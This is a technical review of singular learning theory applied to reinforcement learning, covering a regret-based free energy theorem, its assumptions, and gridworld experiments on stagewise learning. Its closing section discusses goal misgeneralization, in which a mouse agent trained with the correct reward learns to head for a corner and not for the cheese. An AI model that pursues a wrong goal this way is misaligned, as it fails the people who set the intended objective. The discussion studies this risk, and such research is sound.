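Finding circulation in a training run would not prove that feedback caused it, because the noise in SGD can cause circulation even on fixed data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) explains that this noise differs between directions and depends on the weights, so training need not have an equilibrium description. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) derives the resulting force, which acts at right angles to the gradient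 of the effective potential. Feedback differs in that it can make the *average* update circulate, whereas on fixed data the average update still goes downhill on the loss.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) starts instead from non-equilibrium physics and proposes a common theory of network training and prebiotic chemistry. The theory uses two fields, the local rate of entropy production, which measures circulation, and minus the logarithm of the steady density. The case for it is weak so far. The proofs are in companion preprints, the central scaling relation is a conjecture, and one of the two proposed order parameters depends on thresholds that Truong sets by hand. The basic equation has constant noise, so if the drift is just the gradient of the loss plus weight decay, the dynamics satisfy detailed balance and the entropy-production field is zero everywhere.

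The rotating example also appears to contradict the main theorem as informally stated, which is that the gradients of the two fields cannot be parallel everywhere when detailed balance fails. Both fields in the example depend only on the distance from the origin, so their gradients are parallel everywhere, and the example appears to meet all the stated conditions. Truong's weaker claim, that such cases are rare, may still be true.

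### What moves during training

Whether an equilibrium theory has a fixed function to work with depends on which part of the training setup responds to the model.

In one kind of feedback, the model changes **only the trajectories** it trains on. The environment, the reward and the mix of tasks stay the same, and the algorithm trains on fresh data from the current policy. The expected return is therefore a fixed function of the policy's parameters, and the exact policy gradient is its gradient. This is the easiest case, and the one where the free energy formula applies with regret in place of loss.

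Training data is stale when the trajectories come from an older copy of the policy. If the older policy gave nonzero probability to every action the current one might take, exact importance weights recover the gradient of the expected return, so training still optimizes a fixed function. These weights can become extremely large, so practical algorithms usually cap them. Capping biases the update, which is then no longer guaranteed to follow that gradient.

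Retraining that would otherwise converge can diverge when outcomes depend on earlier outcomes. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let each new outcome depend on both the previous outcome and the current model, with strength $\varepsilon$ for each. With squared loss, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between successive models by $2\varepsilon$. Retraining therefore diverges for $\varepsilon$ above a half, although the condition for data without memory would allow any value below 1. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data with arbitrary memory, but the extended theorem describes only the sequence of models as a whole.

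**Bootstrapped targets.** In temporal-difference learning, a network learns to predict the next reward plus its own prediction for the following state, and the update treats that prediction as fixed data. Nota and Thomas note that the update generally has no potential, meaning that it is not the gradient of any function. The method still converges under standard conditions when the model is linear and the data are on-policy.

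**The reward model.** While the reward model is frozen, the policy is trained to maximize a fixed function, the expected learned reward minus any penalty. Whether that function reflects what people want is a separate problem. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, the function changes each round, and there is generally no single function for the whole process. The two networks are then players in a game. When one gains what the other loses, their effects on each other have opposite signs, like the two entries of $A$, and circulation is possible.

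**The tasks.** Many training schemes choose tasks according to how well the model is doing. *Dynamic benchmarks*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, add the failures of current models to the test set, and in self-play the model's opponents are copies of itself. Training can still follow the gradient of a fixed function under some of these schemes. Suppose that task $i$ has success rate $p_i(\theta)$ and appears with a frequency proportional to $g(p_i)$, for instance more often when the model usually fails. The average policy-gradient update is then proportional to $\sum_i g(p_i)\nabla p_i$. This is the gradient of $\sum_i G(p_i)$, where $G$ is the integral of $g$, so training climbs a fixed function, though not the average success rate. The argument fails if success on one task unlocks another. If a second task appears in proportion to success on the first, the update is $\nabla p_1+p_1\nabla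 p_2$. When the two tasks depend on different weights, this update fails the mixed-derivative test, so it is not the gradient of any function.

In one kind of feedback, the model writes the whole corpus that it trains to predict. If the text is unfiltered and comes from the current model, the fixed-data term is exactly zero, because every distribution is the best fit to its own samples. Every model is then performatively stable, so training does not correct the weights when sampling noise moves them. This drift is one route to model collapse. If a share of the data is real, and that share does not depend on the model, the average update for small steps is the share times the real-data gradient, so training still has a fixed objective, the loss on real data.

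This no longer holds when the generated text comes from earlier models, because training on it pulls the weights towards those models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining still converges if the share of generated text is small enough. Keeping only the better answers changes the situation again, because selection acts as a reward.

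## Singular learning theory with regret in place of loss

When a policy generates its own training data but the environment, reward and mix of tasks stay fixed, its expected return is still a fixed function of its weights. Elliott and colleagues use this fact to keep Watanabe's free energy formula while replacing the loss with regret. They reweight each trajectory to correct for the policy that produced it. They first posted the theorem in January 2026, and in a later version they thank Edmund Lau for finding an error in the original form of its main assumption.

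The theorem extends singular learning theory to only part of deep reinforcement learning. It applies when returns are deterministic and the data come, in the long run, from a single suboptimal policy.

### From reward to a posterior

Bayes' rule needs to know how probable the data are under each setting of the weights, and a reward is not a probability. Elliott and colleagues connect the two with a principle from control theory, the Kalman–Todorov duality, which gives an outcome a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The cost of a trajectory $\tau$ that starts in state $s_0$ is its shortfall

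$$g(\tau)=V^*(s_0)-r(\tau),$$

where $V^*(s_0)$ is the best expected return that any policy could get from that start. If some setting of the weights achieves the best return from every start, the average cost of a policy's trajectories is its regret $G(w)$.

This definition comes from the appendix. The main text instead subtracts the return from $R_{\max}$, which is an average over all starts, even though some starts can be harder than others. In a maze with a discount of 0.98 per step, for example, a perfect agent earns 1 if it starts next to the goal and 0.68 if it starts twenty steps away. Subtracting these returns from the average would give even perfect trajectories nonzero costs, some of them negative.

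The data are pairs $(w_i,\tau_i)$, each a trajectory together with the weights of its behaviour policy. The weights are needed because the plain average of the costs only measures how well the old policies did. It does not contain the candidate $w$, so it would leave the prior unchanged. The importance weight $\rho_i(w)=q_w(\tau_i)/q_{w_i}(\tau_i)$ brings the candidate in:

$$G_n(w)=\frac{\rho_1(w)\,g(\tau_1)+\dots+\rho_n(w)\,g(\tau_n)}{n}.$$

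Each term has the right average, because

$$\sum_\tau q_{w_i}(\tau)\,\frac{q_w(\tau)}{q_{w_i}(\tau)}\,g(\tau)=\sum_\tau q_w(\tau)\,g(\tau)=G(w).$$

The cancellation works if the behaviour policy gives nonzero probability to every action the candidate might take. The environment's probabilities also cancel in the ratio, so the learner only has to multiply ratios of action probabilities.

Suppose a wrong answer to a single question has regret 1 and a right answer has regret 0. The behaviour policy answers wrongly with probability 0.5, and the candidate with probability 0.1, so each recorded wrong answer gets weight $0.1/0.5=0.2$. If 6 of 10 recorded answers are wrong, the estimated regret is $6 \times 0.2/10 = 0.12$, close to the true 0.1. The right answers add nothing, so the estimate depends on the candidate only through its probability of repeating the recorded failures.

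The Gibbs posterior follows as before:

$$p(w|D_n)\propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

Unlike the log probability in ordinary Bayesian learning, a reward has no natural scale. Elliott and colleagues cite a theorem of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker to show that this posterior is the canonical choice. Their condition is that updating on two samples in turn must give the same result as updating once on their summed cost. This singles out the exponential form, but $e^{-cnG_n}$ satisfies the condition for every positive constant $c$, so the condition does not fix the units of reward.

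The critical sample size depends on the units of reward. As before, with a complexity gap of 5 and a regret gap of 0.01, it is about 4,170 trajectories. If the reward for a success is 10 instead of 1, the regret gap becomes 0.1 and the critical size drops to about 280, although the task has not changed. The theory can therefore predict the order of transitions more credibly than the number of trajectories at which they happen.

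### The formula and the idea of its proof

For a small region $U$ around a minimum $w_0$ of the regret, the theorem gives

$$F_n(U)=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+o_P(\log n),$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient of the regret and the last term is small compared with $\log n$. At an optimal policy, the first term is exactly zero and only the complexity term remains. Elsewhere the two terms compete as they do in supervised learning. Elliott and colleagues draw a warning for AI safety from this competition: a simple policy that the designers did not intend can hold most of the posterior, even though the intended policy has lower regret, if the intended one is sufficiently more complex.

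The proof must show that $G_n$ is close enough to $G$ for the geometry of $G$ to determine the answer. Away from the optimal policies, it uses Lyapounov's central limit theorem, which requires that no small group of terms dominates the sum. Elliott and colleagues then extend this from individual candidates to whole regions of weight space at once.

Close to an optimal policy, the regret goes to zero, so even small noise could exceed it. Suppose that in suitable coordinates the regret is $u^4$. Watanabe's method works with noise of order $u^2$, the square root of the regret. But one trajectory might contribute $+u$ and another $-u$, which would cancel on average but not in a finite sample. Near $u=0$, these contributions would be much larger than $u^4$.

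The main assumption rules this out by requiring that no trajectory has a negative cost. Every contribution is then a nonnegative function of $u$ that vanishes at $u=0$. The lowest power of $u$ in such a function has a positive coefficient, so the lowest-order terms cannot cancel when the contributions are averaged. Since the average is $u^4$, no contribution can contain a lower power, and Watanabe's calculation then applies.

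Noise is milder near an optimal policy than in supervised learning. Each trajectory's contribution shrinks as fast as the regret does, so noise changes the estimated regret only by a factor close to 1. The constant multiplying $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ in the posterior weight is therefore not random at an optimal policy, though it can be at other minima.

### Luck in the returns

Costs are nonnegative if no reachable trajectory has a return above the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic transitions guarantee this, because a policy could repeat the actions of the highest-return trajectory. The theorem also requires the model to contain an optimal policy.

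Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) meets the requirement on transitions if the checker always gives the same result for the same text. The prompt is the initial state, and each token is appended to the text, so the current text and the chosen token determine the next state. The model picks its tokens at random, but that randomness is part of the policy rather than the transitions.

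The requirement on the model is much harder to meet. $V^*$ is the best return that *any* policy could get, so if any text would pass the checker, the best return for that prompt is 1. The model must then be able to solve every such prompt in the training set with certainty, which no real model can do if the set includes problems beyond its ability. Ambiguous prompts are another obstacle. If the hidden tests sometimes check for one reading of a prompt and sometimes for another, each version has a best return of 1, but no policy can earn 1 on both.

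A noisy checker causes a subtler problem, because the theorem defines a trajectory's return using the *expected* reward of each action, while a single run of an unreliable test gives a random reward. An estimate built from these random rewards is still unbiased, but it is not the estimate in the theorem.

The assumption fails when tools or users are stochastic. Suppose an agent can query either of two services, each of which works nine times in ten, and earns 1 if the query works. The best expected return is 0.9, so the regret is $-0.1$ on a lucky trajectory and 0.9 on an unlucky one. Always using service A and always using service B are both optimal. If the behaviour policy used each half the time, the difference between the two policies' values of $nG_n$ has a standard deviation of $0.6\sqrt n$. With 10,000 trajectories, that is 60, while a gap of 5 in learning coefficient contributes only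 46. With a million, the figures are 600 and 69. Which service the posterior favours therefore depends mostly on chance, and the effect of chance grows relative to that of complexity as data is added.

Treating the random seed as a hidden part of the initial state would make the transitions deterministic, but this only works when the randomness affects every policy equally, as when an outage takes down both services. If service A fails on some seeds and service B on others, $V^*$ becomes the return of an agent that knows which service is down, and no policy that can't see the seed can match it.

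Randomness is probably not fatal when only one policy is optimal, because there are no equally good policies for chance to separate. The proof for minima other than the global one, discussed below, seems to cover this case, although the theorem as stated does not. But language models can usually phrase a correct answer in many ways.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, studied a similar problem in ordinary Bayesian learning. They found that the free energy contains a term missing from the standard formula when several different distributions fit equally well. Elliott and colleagues suggest this result as a possible starting point for stochastic environments. In their May follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that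 "most stochastic environments of practical interest" fall outside the theory.

### Different ways to fail

The theory of stagewise learning needs the formula at policies that are *not* optimal, since every plateau before the last is one of them. The main text states its result on the average loss for any local minimum of the regret. The appendix adds a requirement for minima that are not global, *relatively finite variance*. Write $f(w)$ for one trajectory's contribution to $G_n(w)$. Then, for some constant $C$ and every $w$ near the minimum $w_0$,

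$$\mathbb E\big[(f(w)-f(w_0))^2\big]\le C\,\big(G(w)-G(w_0)\big).$$

If a small change to the policy leaves the regret unchanged, it must also leave every trajectory's contribution unchanged.

An imperfect policy can easily violate this. For example, a policy might always answer a question with one of two wrong answers, A or B. Shifting probability from A to B doesn't change the regret, but it does change the estimate, because A and B will not have appeared equally often in the data. With 10,000 samples from a policy that gave each answer half the time, the counts of A and B differ by about 80 on average. The posterior strongly favours whichever wrong answer came up less often. Because the regret is flat here, $\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives a free energy of 10,000. The true value is about 75 lower on average, a difference larger than many of the complexity terms that the theory is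 meant to compare.

One plateau in the gridworld experiments of Elliott and colleagues appears to have this problem. On that plateau, the agent heads for a corner by any of several routes, and from many starting states every route misses the goal. Elliott and colleagues do not check the condition when they compare two local minima in Section 5 of their paper.

A difference in regret contributes an amount proportional to $n$, which eventually exceeds any error of order $\sqrt n$. With enough data, the posterior therefore still moves to the better policy, as stagewise learning predicts. However, the error can obscure the $\lambda\log n$ term, which determines how long the posterior favors the simpler policy.

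The same condition matters for RLVR on problems that the model cannot fully solve. Even the best policy it can achieve gives wrong answers, and there are usually many different wrong answers it could give.

### Data from a policy that is still learning

The proof assumes that the behaviour parameters $w_1,w_2,\dots$ are given in advance and that the trajectories are independent. It also requires the behaviour parameters to converge to a point $w^*$ that is not optimal, so the data distribution can change but must converge to a fixed one. The limiting noise in the estimate then depends only on trajectories from $w^*$.

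In real training, the trajectories sampled so far determine the next policy. Elliott and colleagues point this out, and when they derive predictions for gradient descent, they use the successive policies of the training run as the $w_i$, a choice the proof does not cover.

The paper states that the estimate is unbiased, $\mathbb E[G_n(w)\,|\,w_1,\dots,w_n]=G(w)$, where the expectation is over trajectories given all the behaviour parameters. This can fail when later parameters depend on earlier trajectories. Suppose that training moves to one policy after a wrong answer and to a different one after a right answer. Then we can tell from $w_2$ whether the first answer was wrong, so conditioning on $w_2$ changes the expected value of the first term.

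A weaker statement still holds. Once training has reached $w_i$, the next trajectory is a fresh sample from $q_{w_i}$, so its contribution averages to $G(w)$ whatever happened earlier. This makes the accumulated error $n(G_n-G)$ a *martingale*, a running total whose next step averages zero given the past. Central limit theorems exist for martingales. A proof along these lines would need three things:

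- The average variance of the steps, given the past, must settle down as training goes on.
- No single step may dominate the total.
- Both conditions must hold across a whole region of weights at once.

The existing proof's bound for the last of these should carry over without much trouble. The proof expands powers of the sum and drops the terms that average to zero, and the same terms drop out for a martingale if the later steps have bounded moments given the past. Different training runs may end at different policies, so the limiting noise could be a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian. That would change the bounded remainder but probably not the $\lambda\log n$ term.

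Requiring convergence to a non-optimal policy looks like the more serious restriction, because successful training approaches an optimal one. In the single-question example, if the behaviour policy is wrong with probability $p_i$ at step $i$, a recorded failure counts as $p/p_i$ towards the regret of a candidate that is wrong with probability $p$. As the behaviour policy improves, failures become rarer and each one counts for more.

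If the policy has one parameter $\theta$, with failure probability $1/(1+e^\theta)$, and follows the exact gradient with step size 1, the failure probability falls roughly as $1/i$. With one sample per step, about ten failures occur in 10,000 steps. The standard deviation of the estimated regret stays near 71 percent of the true regret, however long training continues. A smaller step size reduces this percentage, but not to zero. The $\log n$ term in the free energy is still there, but the remainder is now random.

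The formula no longer holds when improvement is faster. If $p_i=1/i^2$, the expected number of failures over an infinite run is about 1.6. After the last failure, $nG_n$ stops changing, so the free energy stops growing, whereas under the theorem's formula it would grow like $\log n$. The estimate remains unbiased, but only because of failures that carry enormous weights and occur in almost no run. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient as it shrinks, can plausibly produce this faster improvement.

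### Long answers

A trajectory's importance weight is the product of one ratio per action. Suppose that, given the text so far, the ratio at each token has mean 1 and mean square 1.01. The two policies then differ only slightly, as when the behaviour policy gives two tokens probabilities of 50 percent each and the other policy gives them 55 and 45 percent. Over 1,000 tokens, the mean square of the product is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

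It would then take about two million trajectories to estimate even the average weight, which is known to be 1, to within 10 percent. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the mean squared weight is about $10^{43}$. The theorem still holds for any fixed length, because $n$ can grow without limit. But its error terms depend on the bound on the importance weights, so for long answers the formula may only become accurate at sample sizes that no training run will reach.

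At realistic sample sizes, the estimate is also weak because it only penalises failures that appear in the data. A candidate that always gives wrong answers absent from the data has an estimated regret of almost zero, so it scores as well as a perfect policy. More samples soon expose such a candidate if there are only a handful of possible answers, but when the answers are long texts, the data contain a negligible fraction of the possible failures. The main protection is that a network which learns to avoid one wrong answer tends to avoid similar ones, and a result about large $n$ does not measure how much that helps.

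The local learning coefficient itself does not have this problem, because it is a property of the true regret and Elliott and colleagues estimate it from fresh trajectories sampled at each step, without importance weights. So a measured coefficient can be meaningful even when the posterior built from old data is not.

### Certainty requires infinite weights

The theorem assumes that the parameter space is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists this assumption alongside independent, identically distributed data in the usual set-up of singular learning theory. The assumption is awkward in reinforcement learning. Policies in the interior of the space must give every reachable trajectory positive probability, so an optimal policy, which never fails, must lie on the edge whenever failure is possible.

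Neural network policies normally choose actions through a softmax, which turns any finite scores into probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Such a policy becomes deterministic only as its scores go to infinity. A deterministic optimal policy is therefore infinitely far away in weight space, and restricting the weights to a bounded region makes the space compact but excludes that policy.

The one-parameter policy from the previous example becomes perfect only as $\theta\to\infty$, where a standard Gaussian prior on $\theta$ falls off extremely fast. The free energy therefore grows like $(\log n)^2/2$ rather than in proportion to $\log n$. The usual estimate of the learning coefficient, $n$ times the average excess regret under the posterior, is about 5.3 at $n=1{,}000$ and 7.3 at $n=10{,}000$. In a regular one-parameter model, it would settle at $1/2$.

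If $\theta$ is at most 10, the lowest possible failure probability is about 0.000045. This minimum isn't optimal in the theorem's sense, but it satisfies the condition of relatively finite variance, so a modified theorem might cover it. It is less clear what to do for a deep network. The answer may depend on how the prior treats very large weights, which affects only the remainder in the original theorem.

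The theorem also requires the policy to be an analytic function of its weights. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this requirement. The gridworld network that Elliott and colleagues used violates it, because ReLU units and max-pooling introduce kinks.

### Adding a KL penalty

Post-training often penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually by $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(q_w/q_{\rm ref})$ over the policy's own answers. With this penalty, the cost of an answer depends on the weights as well as on the answer. The theorem requires a fixed cost $g(\tau)$, so it does not apply directly.

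The penalised problem may nevertheless be easier. Its best solution is the Gibbs policy, which gives positive probability to every answer that the reference model could produce, so a softmax can represent it with finite scores. For a given prompt and a deterministic reward, reward minus penalty is the same for every answer at this optimum. The counterpart of zero cost for optimal policies therefore holds exactly. The regret becomes

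$$G(w)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_w\,\Vert\,q_{\rm Gibbs}\big),$$

averaged over prompts.

Individual costs can still be negative away from the optimum, so the argument from nonnegative costs fails. But if the importance weights are at most $M$, the mean square of a trajectory's contribution near the optimum is at most about $2M\beta$ times the regret. This is the kind of bound that relatively finite variance requires. So if the model can represent the Gibbs policy, it seems possible to derive a free energy formula for the penalised problem. The learning coefficient would be the same as for supervised learning on samples from the Gibbs policy, because the KL divergence is almost the same in both directions near the optimum.

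The importance weights are still a problem for long answers. The penalty also changes which policies are optimal, so the learning coefficient may differ from that of the unpenalised task.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem describes a posterior, not the policies that training produces. Elliott and colleagues show that the gradient of $G_n$ is an off-policy version of the REINFORCE update, so the two share an objective. But the link between the posterior and the path of gradient descent is unproven here, as it is in supervised learning, and the follow-up by Elliott and colleagues lists this as a limitation.

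In reinforcement learning, training differs from the posterior in ways that it does not in supervised learning. Basic on-policy training uses a batch of trajectories and discards it, while the posterior keeps reweighting every trajectory since the start. Also, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, REINFORCE changes the policy only after successes, while the posterior changes only after failures. The gradients agree on average, but the two methods behave very differently for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged after most attempts, while the posterior moves away from each failure and towards anything not yet tried, including a solution that the model has never produced.

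The posterior may favour a successful strategy long before gradient descent has sampled it. On hard tasks, where early success is rare, the posterior is least likely to predict when a transition will occur during training.

In the follow-up, Elliott and colleagues also extend to reinforcement learning a method that Baker and colleagues developed for supervised learning. The method uses *susceptibilities*, which measure how the posterior average of some quantity responds to a small change in the problem, such as starting more often from a particular state. Elliott and colleagues argue that the method also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models, with changes to the prompts or rewards. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. In ordinary language modelling, each sample from the posterior needs roughly one pass through the network, whereas estimating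 regret requires the model to generate whole answers. Elliott and colleagues suggest looking for a substitute for the regret that takes less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward.

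## Stagewise learning in gridworld agents

The regret theorem describes a posterior, but agents aren't trained by sampling from one. To see whether ordinary training behaves similarly, Elliott and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld small enough to compute the agent's regret exactly. As the theory predicts, the agent moved from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. But the theory predicts the first transition about 1,500 times too early, and the way gradient descent finds rewards seems to explain the timing better.

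### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The agent is a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid, and its goal is to reach a piece of cheese. It moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Reaching the cheese on step $T$ earns $\gamma^{T-1}$, so a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ penalizes delay more heavily. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. The design simplifies an environment that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) used to study agents that learn the wrong goal.

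The network has 15 convolutional layers followed by a small feedforward part, with about 197,000 weights in total. It sees the whole grid and outputs a probability for each move. Elliott and colleagues trained it with plain REINFORCE. Each training step used 9,600 fresh episodes from the current policy, and a run of 8,138 steps took about three hours on one graphics card. For each combination of four values of $\alpha$ (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and three values of $\gamma$ (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99), they trained 14 or 15 networks, each with a different random seed.

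They identified phases from behaviour alone. A policy consists of four probabilities for each of the 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese. Each phase is a set of policies, and a network counts as in a phase when its policy's distance from that set is less than 15 percent of the largest possible distance. Three phases were common.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
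|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 0.51 | 28.4 (5.7) |
| Corner | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.37 | 126.2 (47.0) |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 (85.2) |

The LLCs are averages over 25 seeds at $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$, a setting chosen because most of its runs show all three phases. The regrets are calculated for this report from the phase definitions at the same setting. Within a run, regret plateaued and then fell quickly, and the LLC jumped as regret fell. This is the "opposing staircases" pattern that Chen and colleagues had found in supervised learning.

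### Runs that do not fit the staircase

Some runs skipped the corner phase and went straight from the blind phase to the cheese phase. This happened in every run at $\gamma=0.99$ with $\alpha$ of 0.6 or 0.7. It also happened in 25 of 104 runs in a larger set, which Elliott and colleagues trained for their follow-up at $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$. A few runs in the first experiment passed through a fourth phase, in which the mouse behaves perfectly only when it starts on one side of the cheese.

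The LLC also falls slowly during the cheese phase, while behaviour hardly changes. In ten runs from the follow-up, the rank correlation between the LLC and training time within this phase averaged −0.99. The agent evidently learns a complicated version of the right policy first, then simplifies it over thousands of steps. Because all optimal policies have the same regret, the free energy formula can explain why the simpler version is preferred but not the delay, as with grokking.

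In the follow-up, Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network enters the cheese phase with two routines, a simple one kept from the corner phase for starts below and to the right of the cheese and a new, more complex one for other starts, and that it gradually merges them. Some of their measurements support this, since the two groups of starts affect the regret landscape differently at first and more similarly later. Other results fit the idea less well. Agents trained with $\alpha=1$ simplify in the same way, even though they have no corner phase from which to inherit a routine. When the experimenters altered the network's internal activity to turn the mouse around, some directions were harder to reverse than others, and this difference did not fade as the LLC fell. It was also larger in runs that had skipped the corner phase.

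### How far to trust the LLC estimates

The LLC is estimated with a sampler that perturbs the trained weights, and here the estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret. An LLC of 328.7 therefore means that regret rose by 0.33 on average, which makes the perturbed agent almost as bad as one in the corner phase. This is a large perturbation for estimating a quantity that is supposed to describe the immediate surroundings of a solution.

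A mouse that never finds the cheese has a regret of about 0.86, which also limits the LLC estimate to about 350 in the blind phase and 860 in the cheese phase. Part of the rise in the LLC may simply reflect that a better policy has more room to get worse.

The ceiling is probably not the whole explanation. The estimate is 8 percent of its maximum in the blind phase and 38 percent in the cheese phase. Elliott and colleagues also repeated the estimate using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner and cheese policies both have zero regret. The LLC still often spiked or changed direction at the transition between them, although these estimates were much noisier. The overall size of the weights grew steadily, without steps. The LLC therefore seems to reflect a change inside the network, but its numerical value is less reliable than its direction.

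### Checking the transition times

Elliott and colleagues predicted plateaus separated by sudden drops, with the LLC rising at each drop. They did not predict when the drops would happen. The figures above allow a rough check, which is not in their paper.

From the blind phase to the corner phase, the LLC rises by 97.8 and regret falls by 0.139. The critical sample size then satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{97.8}{0.139}\approx 700,$$

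so $n^*$ is about 6,100 episodes. A single training step uses 9,600, so the posterior would leave the blind phase within the first step. In training, the transition comes after about 990 steps, or 9.5 million episodes.

The critical size depends on the units of reward, so a mismatch in scale is not decisive by itself. The constant terms omitted from the formula could also delay the transition, but they would have to favour the blind policy by about 1.3 million, or nearly 7 per weight in the network.

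The order of the transitions is harder to explain away. The same calculation puts the step from corner to cheese at about 4,600 episodes, which is earlier than the step from blind to corner. The direct step from blind to cheese comes at about 5,000. The corner policy therefore never has the lowest free energy, and the posterior should skip it. Rescaling the reward doesn't change this, because it moves all three crossings together. The conclusion does depend on the LLC estimates, since an LLC below about 110 for the corner phase, instead of 126, would make it briefly dominant. But a test by Elliott and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In 23 runs, the LLC rose significantly more per unit of regret in the first step than in the second, and a posterior that passes through the corner phase requires the opposite.

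The trends across settings are informative too. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps before the corner phase with

$$-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fit is very good, with $R^2=0.993$ and a largest error of 9.1 percent, but it is empirical and not derived from the theory. At $\gamma=0.98$, it puts the transition at about 850 steps for $\alpha=0.4$ and 1,060 for $\alpha=0.7$. If the LLCs stay the same, the free energy formula predicts the opposite trend, with $n^*$ falling from about 7,600 to 5,600, because the regret gap between the two policies grows with $\alpha$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.98 delays the transition by about a third but changes the regret gap by only a few percent.

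An experiment from the follow-up gives perhaps the clearest evidence that timing depends on something other than free energy. Elliott and colleagues removed about twenty of the 14,520 starting positions. In these, the cheese is next to the top-left corner, and the mouse starts along a wall where moving up and left takes it into the corner without touching the cheese. The removed positions make up less than a tenth of a percent of episodes, so the regret gap hardly changes, and there is no obvious reason for the LLCs to change much. Yet the share of runs that reached the cheese phase within 5,000 steps fell from 35 to 18 percent, and the share that did so by the end of training (16,270 steps in these runs) fell from 91 to 67 percent. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner made no significant difference.

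A plausible reason is that a mouse heading for the corner gets stuck there, next to the cheese, for the rest of the episode. It has dozens of chances to step onto the cheese by accident, and REINFORCE learns only from episodes that earn a reward.

### Saddle points instead of a posterior

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, had already explained plateaus in reinforcement learning without using a posterior. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. The policy has some weights for each situation and one that both share. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and write $v_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$, which is near zero when the agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds in situation $k$. Following the exact policy gradient then gives

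$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=v_1\,(2v_1-v_2),$$

and the same with the labels exchanged for $J_2$. The $-v_2$ comes from interference through the shared weight. When one situation is ahead, it can push the other one down. Once the first is mastered, $J_2$ is near 1, $J_1$ is near 0 and every term is tiny. The system is then close to a *saddle point*, where the gradient vanishes although a direction of improvement remains.

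The factor $J_1$ in $v_1$, which slows learning, comes from the feedback between policy and data, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. When Schaul and colleagues trained the same policy on the correct answers by supervised learning, both this factor and the plateau disappeared. Collecting the data with uniformly random actions also removed the plateau. With on-policy data, about 20 percent of runs from a poor start slowed to a rate of improvement below 0.00001. With eight situations instead of two, there were more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

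The corner phase looks very much like one of these saddle points. If the cheese is immediately to the right of a mouse in this phase, the mouse will never reach it. Giving a small probability to moving right there improves the expected return and has no downside, so the corner policy is not a local minimum of regret over policies, although the free energy comparison treats it as one. The mouse stays on the plateau because it almost never tries the move.

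The rise in the LLC does not show which of the two accounts is correct. Networks that start from small weights can also move from one saddle point to the next in supervised learning, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how their complexity appears to increase along the way. Theorists have proved this for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not for all of training in deeper networks.

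Changing how the agent collects its data would be a better test. A policy's expected regret does not depend on which policy gathered the data. If the mouse explored at random and the algorithm corrected for this with importance weights, the leading terms of the free energy would therefore stay the same, but the saddle-point account predicts that the plateaus would shrink or vanish. Long episodes would make the importance weights noisy, but the experiment looks feasible on a smaller grid.

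### From simplicity to the wrong goal

If training stops during the corner phase, the agent is capable but heads for the wrong place. Elliott and colleagues see this as an example of a general problem for AI alignment. Their argument can be set out in five premises.

1. Training ends after a finite amount of data, which the available computing power limits.
2. The intended policy has the lowest regret, and a policy with a different goal has a regret higher by $\delta G$.
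3. The policy with the wrong goal is simpler, with an LLC lower by $\delta\lambda$.
4. The posterior prefers the simpler policy while $\delta\lambda>\dfrac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G$.
5. Training by gradient descent selects policies roughly as the posterior does.

Training can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal even if the reward is correct and the network can represent the right policy. More data helps, provided the two goals lead to different rewards somewhere in training.

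The fourth premise follows from the free energy formula under the theorem's assumptions, but the risk it describes is quite small. After 78 million episodes, the length of a full run, the posterior would prefer the corner policy to the cheese policy only if fewer than about one episode in 13,000 placed the cheese at random. But even with 60 percent of episodes random, about two thirds of the follow-up runs had still not reached the cheese phase after 5,000 steps. The fifth premise therefore fails in this experiment, and its failure makes the problem worse. An alignment argument based on slow escape from saddle points would have better support here than the one based on free energy.

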